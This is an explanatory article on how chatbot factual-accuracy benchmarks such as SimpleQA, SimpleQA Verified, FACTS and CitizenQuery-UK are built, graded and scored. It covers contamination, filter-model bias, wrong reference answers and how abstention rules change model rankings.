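# Comparing general-purpose chatbots on factual questions with known answers: methods, pitfalls and results

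## What is being compared and how a test is put together

A chatbot comparison is a test in which evaluators put the same factual questions to several chatbots (usually ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a few others) and check the replies against answers they verified beforehand. University researchers, AI companies, fact-checkers, consumer groups and doctors all run such tests. Most publish a percentage for each chatbot, sometimes with a ranking. The percentage depends on the chatbot and on a series of decisions the evaluators made.

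In every such test, a chatbot answers a set of questions, and someone grades each reply against a verified reference answer and adds up the grades. The test condition is the circumstances in which the chatbot answers, such as with or without web search, or in a new or existing conversation.

### One question from start to finish

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 short questions from Google. One of them is "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?", and the reference answer is June 24, 1896. Test questions don't get much simpler than this, but turning it into a score still takes a surprising number of choices.

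If the question were just "when was Racim born?", both "1896" and "in the 1890s" would be fair replies, and the grader would have to decide how precise the answer has to be. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, presented SimpleQA, the OpenAI question set from which the Google researchers drew theirs. They told their question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of just "when". They also wanted answers that stay the same over time, such as a birth date, rather than ones that can change, such as the name of a country's prime minister.

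Evaluators prefer questions about obscure facts, such as ones about Racim rather than Picasso, because strong models would all get full marks on the famous ones. A score on such a set is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot gets everyday questions wrong.

Each reference answer needs a source, and sources can disagree even about dates. Wei and colleagues found reputable websites that give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Test makers also have to decide how precise an answer should be. Haas and colleagues corrected reference answers to date questions that were too specific or not specific enough for the question. For many numerical questions, they added an acceptable range to the reference answer. For example, the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, can be anywhere between 33.7586 and 33.8022.

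Next, the evaluators decide which tools the chatbot may use. Haas and colleagues allowed none, so a model had to produce Racim's birthday from what it learned in training. This is called a closed-book test, a term borrowed from exams. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared a model in this position to a student who has to memorize the material before the exam. In a search-enabled test, the chatbot may search the web before answering. Any encyclopedia entry on Racim gives his birthday, so the question then tests whether the chatbot searches at all, finds a sound page and copies the date correctly. Search-enabled scores are therefore a poor measure of what a model has stored, and a closed-book score is a poor guide to how well a chatbot that searches by default will answer.

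The evaluators also choose the form of the reply. In free response the chatbot writes its own answer, and in multiple choice it picks one from a list. Given four dates to pick from, a chatbot with no information about Racim would guess correctly a quarter of the time, but it would be very unlikely to guess the exact day in free response. Free response takes more work to grade because somebody has to read and judge each reply, whereas grading multiple choice only requires matching a letter.

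For free responses, Wei and colleagues use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The third is for abstentions, replies in which the chatbot declines to answer or doesn't commit to an answer. Haas and colleagues kept the three grades and rewrote parts of the grader's instructions. Here is how those instructions would apply to some imagined replies about Racim.

| Imagined reply | Grade | Reason |
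| --- | --- | --- |
| "24 June 1896" | Correct | Order and punctuation do not matter |
| "June 24, 1896. He later founded a school of miniature painting with his brother." | Correct | The grader ignores extra detail that does not contradict the reference answer |
| "I'm not certain, but I think June 24, 1898" | Incorrect | The reply commits to a wrong date, and the hedge does not excuse it |
| "Either 1896 or 1898, I can't tell which" | Not attempted | The reply never settles on one candidate |
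| "I don't have a reliable birth date for him" | Not attempted | The reply offers no date and contradicts nothing |

A reply of just "1896" is harder to grade. The instructions include a similar case, a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's two children. "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, while a reply that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted. So the grade for a partial answer can depend on whether the chatbot acknowledges that it is incomplete.

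A person or a program has to apply these rules. Haas and colleagues used an automated grader, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) instructed to compare each reply with the reference answer and assign a grade. Before such graders existed, researchers often used software that put both answers into lower case, removed the punctuation and looked for an exact match. Roberts and colleagues noticed that this method marks "April 15th" wrong when the reference answer is "April 15". It would also mark "24 June 1896" wrong when the reference answer is "June 24, 1896".

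The last step is to total the results. Suppose a chatbot gets ten questions, answers six correctly and two wrongly, and declines the other two. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answered correctly, is 60 percent. Its accuracy when attempted, the share of correct answers among the questions it tried to answer, is six out of eight, or 75 percent. A second chatbot that tries all ten and gets seven right scores 70 percent on both measures. The same replies therefore put the second chatbot ahead on accuracy and the first ahead on accuracy when attempted.

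### Accuracy, truthfulness and clarity

Clarity, or how easily a reader can follow a reply, is separate from accuracy. A chatbot can state the wrong date clearly or put the right one in the fourth paragraph of a tedious reply. Clarity has no reference answer, so evaluators who care about it have to ask people for ratings and keep those ratings separate from the accuracy grades. If a study combines both into a single "quality" score, readers cannot tell whether the winner was more often right or just wrote better.

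Truthfulness differs from accuracy. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts a reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, though its accuracy, in the sense used above, would be zero. For this reason, the paper scores informativeness separately.

Some evaluators judge more than factual accuracy. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes how the British fact-checking charity Full Fact puts the same questions to leading models every day and judges the replies on five criteria. These are factuality, transparency (citing good sources and admitting uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to a democracy. A chatbot could do well on some of these and badly on others, so a headline about "the best chatbot" is incomplete without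 the criteria used.

### The model and the product

"Chatbot" can mean the model, which is the trained network that takes in text and computes what text should follow, or the product that a company builds around the model and offers as an app or website. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a user's question to the text on the screen into nine layers, one of which is the model. Several of the other layers can plausibly change whether the answer is correct.

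Hidden instructions are one such layer. A company can place a text, called the system prompt, before every conversation without showing it to the user in the chat. *System prompts* states that Anthropic's Claude apps do this, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises the text from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which testers and developers query a model directly. Anyone who tests Claude through the API is therefore testing it without the instructions that app users get, unless they add similar ones themselves.

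The model that replies can also vary. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the free and Go plans get a model called GPT-5.6 Luna. Paying users can get GPT-6 or GPT-6.2, and can set how much intermediate reasoning the model does before it answers. The levels run from Instant to Extra High, with a separate Pro option above them, and the choice depends on the plan. When a user reaches the limit for this reasoning, ChatGPT may continue with another model. A report that "ChatGPT got Racim's birthday wrong" could therefore refer to any of several models and settings.

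Most people use chatbots through an app, but researchers don't always test the app, mainly because doing so is slow. A tester can send thousands of questions through an API in a batch, with settings that other researchers can copy. Testing an app means typing the questions by hand or writing software to operate a browser, which the company's terms of service may restrict. Apps also allow less control. Wang and colleagues could switch off web search in ChatGPT and Claude but found no way to do so in Gemini, so they had to put a request not to search in front of each question. This is weaker than a true closed-book condition because Gemini might ignore the request.

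Outside testers also usually cannot tell exactly which model version produced each reply in an app, because companies do not generally disclose it. Wang and colleagues used documentation and the names shown on screen to match each app to the closest model available through the API, and they say the match is approximate. The choice between app and API is best treated as part of the test condition, because API results apply to a model under stated settings, while app results apply to a product on a particular plan in a particular week.

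Many studies have been vague about this, at least in medicine. The CHART Collaborative (2025) drew up its *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* because reporting standards varied so much that the studies were hard to interpret. In *The CHART Checklist*, the group tells researchers to state the name, version and release date of both the model and the chatbot, so reporting only "ChatGPT" is not enough.

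### Why the same question can get different answers

A chatbot asked the same question about Racim twice may give two different dates. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "1896" has a 70 percent chance when the model reaches the year and "1898" has 20 percent, most replies will give the correct year, 1896, but a fair number will not.

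Testers who use an API can often switch off this randomness by having the software always choose the most likely token. Replies still vary, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. The server handles requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a different order produces slightly different rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice. In a live product, the search results may also have changed. Because one reply is only a sample of what the chatbot might have written, careful evaluators ask each question more than once.

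### The early question sets

The three best-known early question sets predate present-day chatbots, and researchers built two of them to test reading rather than stored knowledge. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) paired some 95,000 questions and answers from trivia and quiz-league websites with documents, to test whether a system could find the answer in a text. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) did something similar with real Google queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page that might or might not contain the answer. These queries are messier than quiz questions because many have several acceptable answers. Roberts and colleagues later gave a model the questions from both sets without the documents, which turned the reading tests into closed-book tests of stored knowledge. The 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (Lin and colleagues, 2021) invite popular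 misconceptions, for example by asking what happens to someone who smashes a mirror, because a model that learns from human writing may also learn human errors. The set has free-response and multiple-choice versions. Haas and colleagues note that all three sets are now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the sets to separate them. SimpleQA and its successors have taken their place.

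### Which design suits which question

Fixed question sets with checked answers are good for measuring how much a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. Anyone can rerun them under the same conditions. But the questions tend to become public, and once they or their answers appear in a model's training data (contamination), the model may score well because it has memorized the test.

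Automated tests of live chatbots on the day's news avoid most of that, since the questions are new each time. They are useful for checking whether a current chatbot gets recent events right. They are a weaker measure of what the model has stored, because a chatbot with search may have just looked up the answer.

Audits by fact-checkers, journalists and consumer groups are better suited to testing whether a chatbot's replies would misinform an ordinary person. These professionals read the whole reply, including its sources and omissions, and judge it as they would a newspaper article or consumer advice. Expert ratings in medicine follow the same approach. Doctors often rate clarity as well as accuracy, because a correct reply can still confuse a patient.

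Researchers cannot tell from any of these designs alone whether a three-point gap between two chatbots is meaningful. They also have to test the measurement by having a second grader score the same replies, asking the same question many times, and rerunning the whole test after the company has updated the model.

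## Question sets with checked answers

Anyone who reruns a fixed question set accepts its builders' choices about where the questions come from, and these choices vary widely. Paid writers composed the questions in SimpleQA. FACTS Parametric starts from questions that many users ask, AA-Omniscience starts from professional and academic publications, and CitizenQuery-UK starts from the British government's website.

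### Where the questions come from

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The writer of each question had to link a page that supported the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two websites. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 questions.

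Google's FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*) started with questions that reflect the interests of many users, then kept those on the least frequent topics because popular questions tend to be easy. The questions read like search queries, for example "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using web search, and the team kept only questions whose answers were supported by a Wikipedia page. They chose Wikipedia because developers are widely assumed to train their models on it, so a model that gets an answer wrong was probably trained on the fact. Three human annotators then checked each question and answer.

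Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, used a more automated method. For *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), it had GPT-5 read authoritative publications and write, filter and revise 6,000 questions on 42 topics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton (24.8). The topics fall into six domains, including law, health and software engineering, that together account for 44 percent of US wages. People only review and validate the questions, so the set is easy to extend. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

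*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions with expected answers that a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, generated from 2,781 gov.uk pages. The model wrote each question for an invented person with a given age, education, income and region, in a style modeled on posts from Reddit and similar forums.

| Set | Size | Who wrote the questions | Who checked the answers | What is public |
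| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | Paid trainers | A second trainer, and a third for 1,000 questions | Everything |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | Users, after filtering | Three annotators per question | Half |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, with human review | A tenth |
| CitizenQuery-UK | 22,066 | Qwen 2.5 72B | Three annotators, for a sample of 100 pairs | All but a separate private part |

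### What makes a question gradable

A grader can mark a reply right or wrong only if the question has one right answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore required each question to ask for a single fact and to make clear what kind of answer was expected. The answer had to be short, such as a name or a number. They excluded yes/no questions because a model can guess the answers.

The answer also has to stay the same over time. "What is the capital of France?" meets this requirement, and so does "Who was the US president in 1995?", because it specifies the year. Wei and colleagues were stricter about how a question could specify a time. They let writers ask about a character's partner in season 13 of a TV show, but banned questions that simply added "as of 2023", which they found contrived.

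Many draft questions fail these rules. GPT-5 first wrote a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases fit that description, so it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when someone last modified the Python 3.13 documentation, because the answer depends on knowing one particular page, so the question is a poor test of Python knowledge.

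Some doubtful questions remain after checking. FACTS Parametric includes "cristian mijares record", with the answer 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The answer contains three numbers and would change if the boxer fought again.

Finally, sources have to agree. Two supporting websites are a reasonable safeguard, but they don't rule out a second correct answer. For example, one SimpleQA question was about the year the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

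CitizenQuery-UK drops most of these rules for realism. Someone asking how to claim a benefit needs several steps, so the expected answers average about 500 characters. Because government rules change, Majithia and colleagues accept that their expected answers start going out of date almost as soon as they are published, and plan regular updates.

A model that answers the short questions in the stricter sets accurately may not write long replies accurately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) leaves this question open.

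### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Google's researchers thought SimpleQA was too repetitive and contained too many errors. Haas and colleagues cut it down to SimpleQA Verified in these steps:

| Step | Removed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Drop questions with similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 |
| Drop questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 |
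| Drop questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Drop ambiguous or conflicting non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Drop conflicting numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 |
| Drop questions that leading models all got right | 73 | 1,000 |

Half of the cuts (the first three steps) deal with repetition. To find questions with similar meanings, the researchers used software that converts each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists. They found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded and kept only one, about Tipacoque. They then compared the questions' wording and found smaller clusters, such as eight questions about the codes of regional transport offices in India.

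Haas and colleagues suspect that the trainers had the wrong incentives. A trainer who found a kind of question that GPT-4 kept getting wrong presumably had little reason to look for another. The 119 questions about Colombian founding dates make up 2.7 percent of SimpleQA, so a model that happened to have learned a list of those dates could gain almost three points.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. Haas and colleagues dropped every question whose source pages came from publishers that use such controls against Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They reasoned that an obscure fact may appear on very few websites, so a developer that respects the publisher's wishes might have nowhere else to get it.

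This seems fair to the developers, but it makes the test less representative. It removed 30 percent of the remaining questions, and any subject that the restrictive publishers cover especially well is now underrepresented. The overall difficulty hardly changed, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score went from 54.4 to 55.0. (That score combines accuracy with accuracy when attempted.)

Dates made up a third of the answers in SimpleQA, which would penalize a model that is unusually bad at dates. SimpleQA Verified reduced their share to 22 percent, according to the research group Epoch AI, which runs the test on new models.

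The researchers then looked for conflicting sources, using the original links and several models with web search. They removed questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer, and corrected reference answers and links where they could. For numerical questions, they required the sources' figures to be within 5 percent of the reference answer. Some of the original links were dead or irrelevant, including one that led to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible.

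### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

The last step in the table made the test harder again, because Haas and colleagues had noticed that removing bad questions makes a test easier and wanted to leave room for future models to improve. Throughout the process, when choosing between similar questions, they also preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly.

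Most builders try their questions on chatbots to make sure the questions are hard enough. For SimpleQA, trainers saw four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. FACTS Parametric kept only questions that none of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had answered correctly. Artificial Analysis tried its questions on models from many companies.

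The low SimpleQA scores look alarming, and The Decoder (2024), a German technology news site, reported them as a sign of how inaccurate the models are in general. The article's author later apologized and added a correction explaining that OpenAI had picked the questions because they cause trouble for the models.

The filter can also bias the comparison against the models used in it. Suppose models A and B each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, and whether A gets a question right is unrelated to whether B does. If the builders keep only the 500 questions that A got wrong, A will score zero and B about 50 percent, even though they did equally well on the full set. The effect is much weaker in real tests because builders use several models and because models tend to get the same facts wrong.

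Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing Claude models, which weren't used to select the questions. The best of them got only 29 percent right, so the questions are hard for other models too. The selection could still have put GPT-4 and related models at a smaller disadvantage.

Results on SimpleQA Verified suggest such a penalty. GPT-4o, one of the filter models, scored 3.5 points lower on it than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of another filter model, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. The average score across all tested models barely changed. The change in topics could also explain some of these drops. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor of the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points. Still, a gap of three or four points between two models on this test could come from the choice of filter models.

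Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models so that none of the commercial models they were going to rank would influence which questions they kept.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Wei and colleagues estimated SimpleQA's error rate by having a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The automated grader marked 56 of those answers as wrong. The researchers reviewed all 56 and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader and 13 to mistakes by the third trainer, such as giving only the year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 revealed problems with the question or its reference answer, so the researchers put the error rate at about 3 percent.

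If 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong and the errors are random, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97 percent. A model that answers 40 percent correctly will lose only about one point. Random errors therefore have little effect on comparisons of mid-scoring models, but they matter a lot near the top, where most of the remaining apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference answers. Errors that aren't random can also raise a model's score. If a model learned a wrong date from the same website as the question writer, its wrong answer will be marked correct.

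Filtering for hard questions raises the share with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers, and the builders keep only the questions that every model in a group misses. If the models all miss a tenth of the 9,700 sound questions and nearly all of the 300 bad ones, about 1,270 questions remain, and almost a quarter of them are bad.

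Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect in image recognition, using 50,000 test images that researchers had carefully relabeled. The original labels were wrong for 11 percent of all the images, and for 61 percent of the images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. These numbers won't carry over directly to factual questions, but the mechanism is the same.

The obvious remedy is to check the answers after filtering. For ImageNet-A, a set of hard images, people picked out the clear images after the filter, and Guo found no more errors there than in ordinary test images. For SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, people also checked the answers after the models had failed.

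I would expect the 3 percent estimate for SimpleQA to be on the low side for its hardest questions.

Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12 percent, when they checked for ambiguity and conflicting sources. Their standards were stricter than OpenAI's, which explains some of the difference. In earlier steps, they had also favored questions that three leading models got wrong, which are the most likely to be flawed.

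Cleaning the questions changed the scores even though the model stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when the researchers removed the conflicting questions, and to 58.4 when they allowed a range for numerical answers. The final filter for difficulty lowered it to 55.6.

Errors can also spread from one question set to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes mistakes in older sets that reappear unchanged in newer ones because the later builders assumed the old answers were correct. Haas and colleagues did recheck the answers they inherited, but their set still contains any error that both teams missed.

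### Companies that rank their own models

Google created both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, and a Gemini model came first in the paper introducing each test. An OpenAI model came first in OpenAI's SimpleQA paper.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both SimpleQA Verified, which Google edited, and the original SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, with almost the same score on each. This is a good reason to think that Google's editing doesn't explain the model's lead on SimpleQA Verified.

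FACTS Parametric is harder to judge because Gemini 2.5 Pro both drafted its answers and grades the replies. Annotators discarded questions whose drafted answer was wrong and had no simple fix, so facts that Gemini can find were more likely to be included. If Gemini models also tend to recall those facts, the test slightly favors them. The outside annotators and the open-weight filter reduce this problem but don't remove it.

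Independent testers can have a similar problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor GPT-5 and its relatives. If so, the advantage was not enough to beat Claude 4.1 Opus, which came first on their main measure.

### Contamination and private questions

Contamination raises a model's score without improving its knowledge of anything outside the test. A model that knows half the answers and has also memorized a leaked tenth of the test will score about 55 percent instead of 50.

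Sometimes a model's output shows that it has memorized a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives examples from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After answering one test question, a model went on to write out the next ones in their original order, with worked solutions, though those questions weren't in the prompt.

Contamination is usually harder to detect, especially with factual questions. A model may have learned Mohammed Racim's birthday from an encyclopedia, which is what the test is supposed to measure, or from a copy of the test, and the reply looks the same either way. Developers can delete exact copies of a test from their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, online discussions and AI-generated training texts can still reveal the answers. On SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI suspects contamination in one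 model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

The usual defense is to keep questions private. Artificial Analysis has published only 600 of its 6,000 questions, since a developer that trained on the whole set could quickly make it useless. It chose the 600 so that models score about the same on them as on the full set, so if a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. Google keeps half of FACTS Parametric private, and its subsidiary Kaggle runs the tests.

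Outsiders can't check the reference answers in a private question set. Google's researchers could find the Colombian municipalities and the conflicting sources only because OpenAI had published all of SimpleQA. If a model developer owns a private set, it can still see the questions and answers, though its competitors can't.

### When models may search

Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified once they can use tools such as web search. This is expected because the question writers started from web pages that contain the answers. A company that advertises a very high SimpleQA score may therefore have tested its model with search turned on.

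A model that searches the web can also find the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three search-enabled models from Perplexity on SimpleQA and recorded which pages they retrieved. For about 1 percent of the questions, the models found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. Two of the three models got all of those questions right, about 7 percentage points better than on the rest, though there were too few of them to be sure of the difference.

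A 7-point gain on 1 percent of the questions adds less than a tenth of a point to the total, so these copies can't explain the near-perfect scores. Scores also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages older than the test, which suggests that other pages published since then may leak answers too.

To test searching properly, questions have to take more than one lookup. Cheng and colleagues built a separate set of such questions, FACTS Search. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. All models use the same search engine. The 15 models they tested scored between 60 and 84 percent, compared with 16 to 76 percent on the closed-book set, FACTS Parametric. Claude 4.5 Opus got 31 percent on the closed-book set and 73 percent on the search set. These scores show that a closed-book ranking can be a poor predictor of a search-enabled one, but they don't measure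 how much search helped, because the two sets have different questions.

### Eleven models on British government services

Majithia and colleagues used CitizenQuery-UK to test 11 models through APIs, without web search. The expected answers contain several facts, so the researchers scored individual claims instead of marking whole replies right or wrong. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split both the reply and the expected answer into single claims and checked which of the reply's claims the expected answer supported.

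The score combines two shares using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value. The first is the share of the reply's claims that are supported. The second is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. If a reply makes eight claims, four of them supported, and the expected answer has five facts, the shares are 0.5 and 0.8, and the score is 0.62.

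| Model | Mean score | Median score | Abstained | Extra claims per reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
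| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the best mean, while ChatGPT o3 and ChatGPT 5.2 have the best medians. A typical reply from the two ChatGPT models matched the government's information almost perfectly, but enough of their replies were badly wrong to lower their means. All 11 models show this pattern to some degree. Majithia and colleagues consider it a serious obstacle to trusting the models, because users can't tell in advance which replies will be bad.

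The Open Data Institute, the London nonprofit behind the project, published some of the wrong answers. One, from Llama 3.1 8B, was that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who believed this could spend money and worry needlessly. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

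Every model wrote more than the government's information required. Claude 4.5 Haiku made almost 17 more claims per reply than the expected answer contained. Its high score is a little odd because the scoring is supposed to penalize padding. If an expected answer has ten facts and a reply makes 27 claims, the reply can only score 0.87 if about 21 of those claims are supported. The grader must then have matched some facts to two or more claims, either because the reply repeated itself or because the grader was lenient. However, the researchers compared a sample of the grader's decisions with human judgments and found only minor differences. Llama 3.1 8B also graded its own replies, so its third place is somewhat less reliable.

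The researchers then showed the models three sample answers in the style they wanted. Six models made fewer claims as a result, and five of them scored lower. When asked for shorter replies, the models apparently dropped correct information along with the padding.

Abstentions were very rare. The software that detected them wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of real answers, so most of the rates in the table are too low to distinguish from detection errors. Only Kimi K2, the model with the lowest mean score, clearly abstained more often than this error rate. The Open Data Institute wants models to abstain more often because it considers no advice better than bad advice about government services. However, its scoring does little to reward abstaining, since it leaves abstentions out of the average and reports them separately.

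## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Evaluators who include abstentions in the score count them either as failures or as better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one. The choice can change a model's ranking. In one table from September 2025, the same model ranks ninth under one rule and first under another.

### Five formulas

The table below applies five formulas to the two imaginary chatbots from the ten-question example. Chatbot A got six questions right, got two wrong and declined two, while chatbot B got seven right and three wrong. In the formulas, C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers, and N the number of questions.

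| Measure | Formula | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | C / N | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy when attempted | C / (C + W) | 75% | 70% |
| F1 | 2C / (N + C + W) | 67% | 70% |
| Correct minus incorrect | 100 × (C − W) / N | 40 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | W / (N − C) | 50% | 100% |

SimpleQA Verified uses F1 as its main score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, which simplifies to the formula in the table. AA-Omniscience uses correct minus incorrect as its main score, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score. It runs from −100 to 100, and a chatbot that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. A and B tie on it because B has one more right answer and one more wrong answer than A.

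Jackson and colleagues use a fourth grade, partially correct, for accurate replies at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the heating value of coal coke is 24.8. Like an abstention, a partially correct reply does not change the net score.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a chatbot didn't get right, including those on which it abstained or gave a partial answer. A chatbot that gets 99 of 100 questions right and the last one wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

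Gemini 3 Pro Preview once led AA-Omniscience with an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. The hallucination rate applies only to the 46 percent of questions that the model didn't get right, so about 40 percent of all its replies were wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, misreads the rate as a share of all answers, but the accuracy and hallucination rate would then add up to more than 100 percent.

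### Thirteen models in September 2025

Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified. The models are old, but the results are detailed enough to rank them under all five rules. The last two columns can be calculated from the others, because the number of wrong answers is the number of attempted questions minus the number of correct answers. Each model's rank is in parentheses.

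| Model | Attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy when attempted | F1 | Correct minus incorrect | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3 (1) | 55.9 (1) | 55.6 (1) | 11.7 (1) | 98% (11) |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9 (3) | 53.8 (3) | 52.3 (2) | 7.2 (2) | 89% (6) |
| o3 | 99.3% | 51.6 (2) | 52.0 (4) | 51.9 (3) | 3.9 (3) | 99% (12=) |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.8 (4) | 40.1 (6) | 39.9 (4) | −19.7 (7) | 99% (12=) |
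| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4 (5) | 35.5 (8) | 34.9 (5) | −28.2 (9) | 95% (7=) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 32.7 (6) | 33.9 (9) | 33.3 (6) | −31.0 (10) | 95% (7=) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2 (9) | 54.1 (2) | 28.3 (7) | 2.9 (4) | 20% (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8 (7) | 28.7 (10) | 28.2 (8) | −41.3 (11) | 96% (10) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3 (10) | 42.8 (5) | 24.6 (9) | −5.8 (5) | 28% (3) |
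| o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0 (8) | 23.8 (12) | 23.4 (10) | −50.5 (12) | 95% (7=) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9% | 12.5 (11) | 36.9 (7) | 18.7 (11) | −8.9 (6) | 24% (2) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42.2% | 10.2 (12=) | 24.2 (11) | 14.4 (12) | −21.8 (8) | 36% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.0% | 10.2 (12=) | 12.1 (13) | 11.1 (13) | −63.6 (13) | 82% (5) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first under four of the rules and eleventh under the fifth. It answered almost every question, getting 553 right and 436 wrong. Claude Opus 4 got 192 right and 163 wrong, and abstained on the other 645. As a result, it ranks ninth on accuracy but has the lowest hallucination rate.

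Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly had more of the facts stored than Opus 4. Opus 4 declined 645 questions, and it would have needed to get 56 percent of them right to match Gemini's accuracy. It got only 54 percent right on the questions it answered, which were presumably easier for it.

Accuracy when attempted hides this difference because it counts only the questions each model answered, and those differ between models. The two models score nearly the same on it, at 55.9 and 54.1. A chatbot could score 100 percent by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

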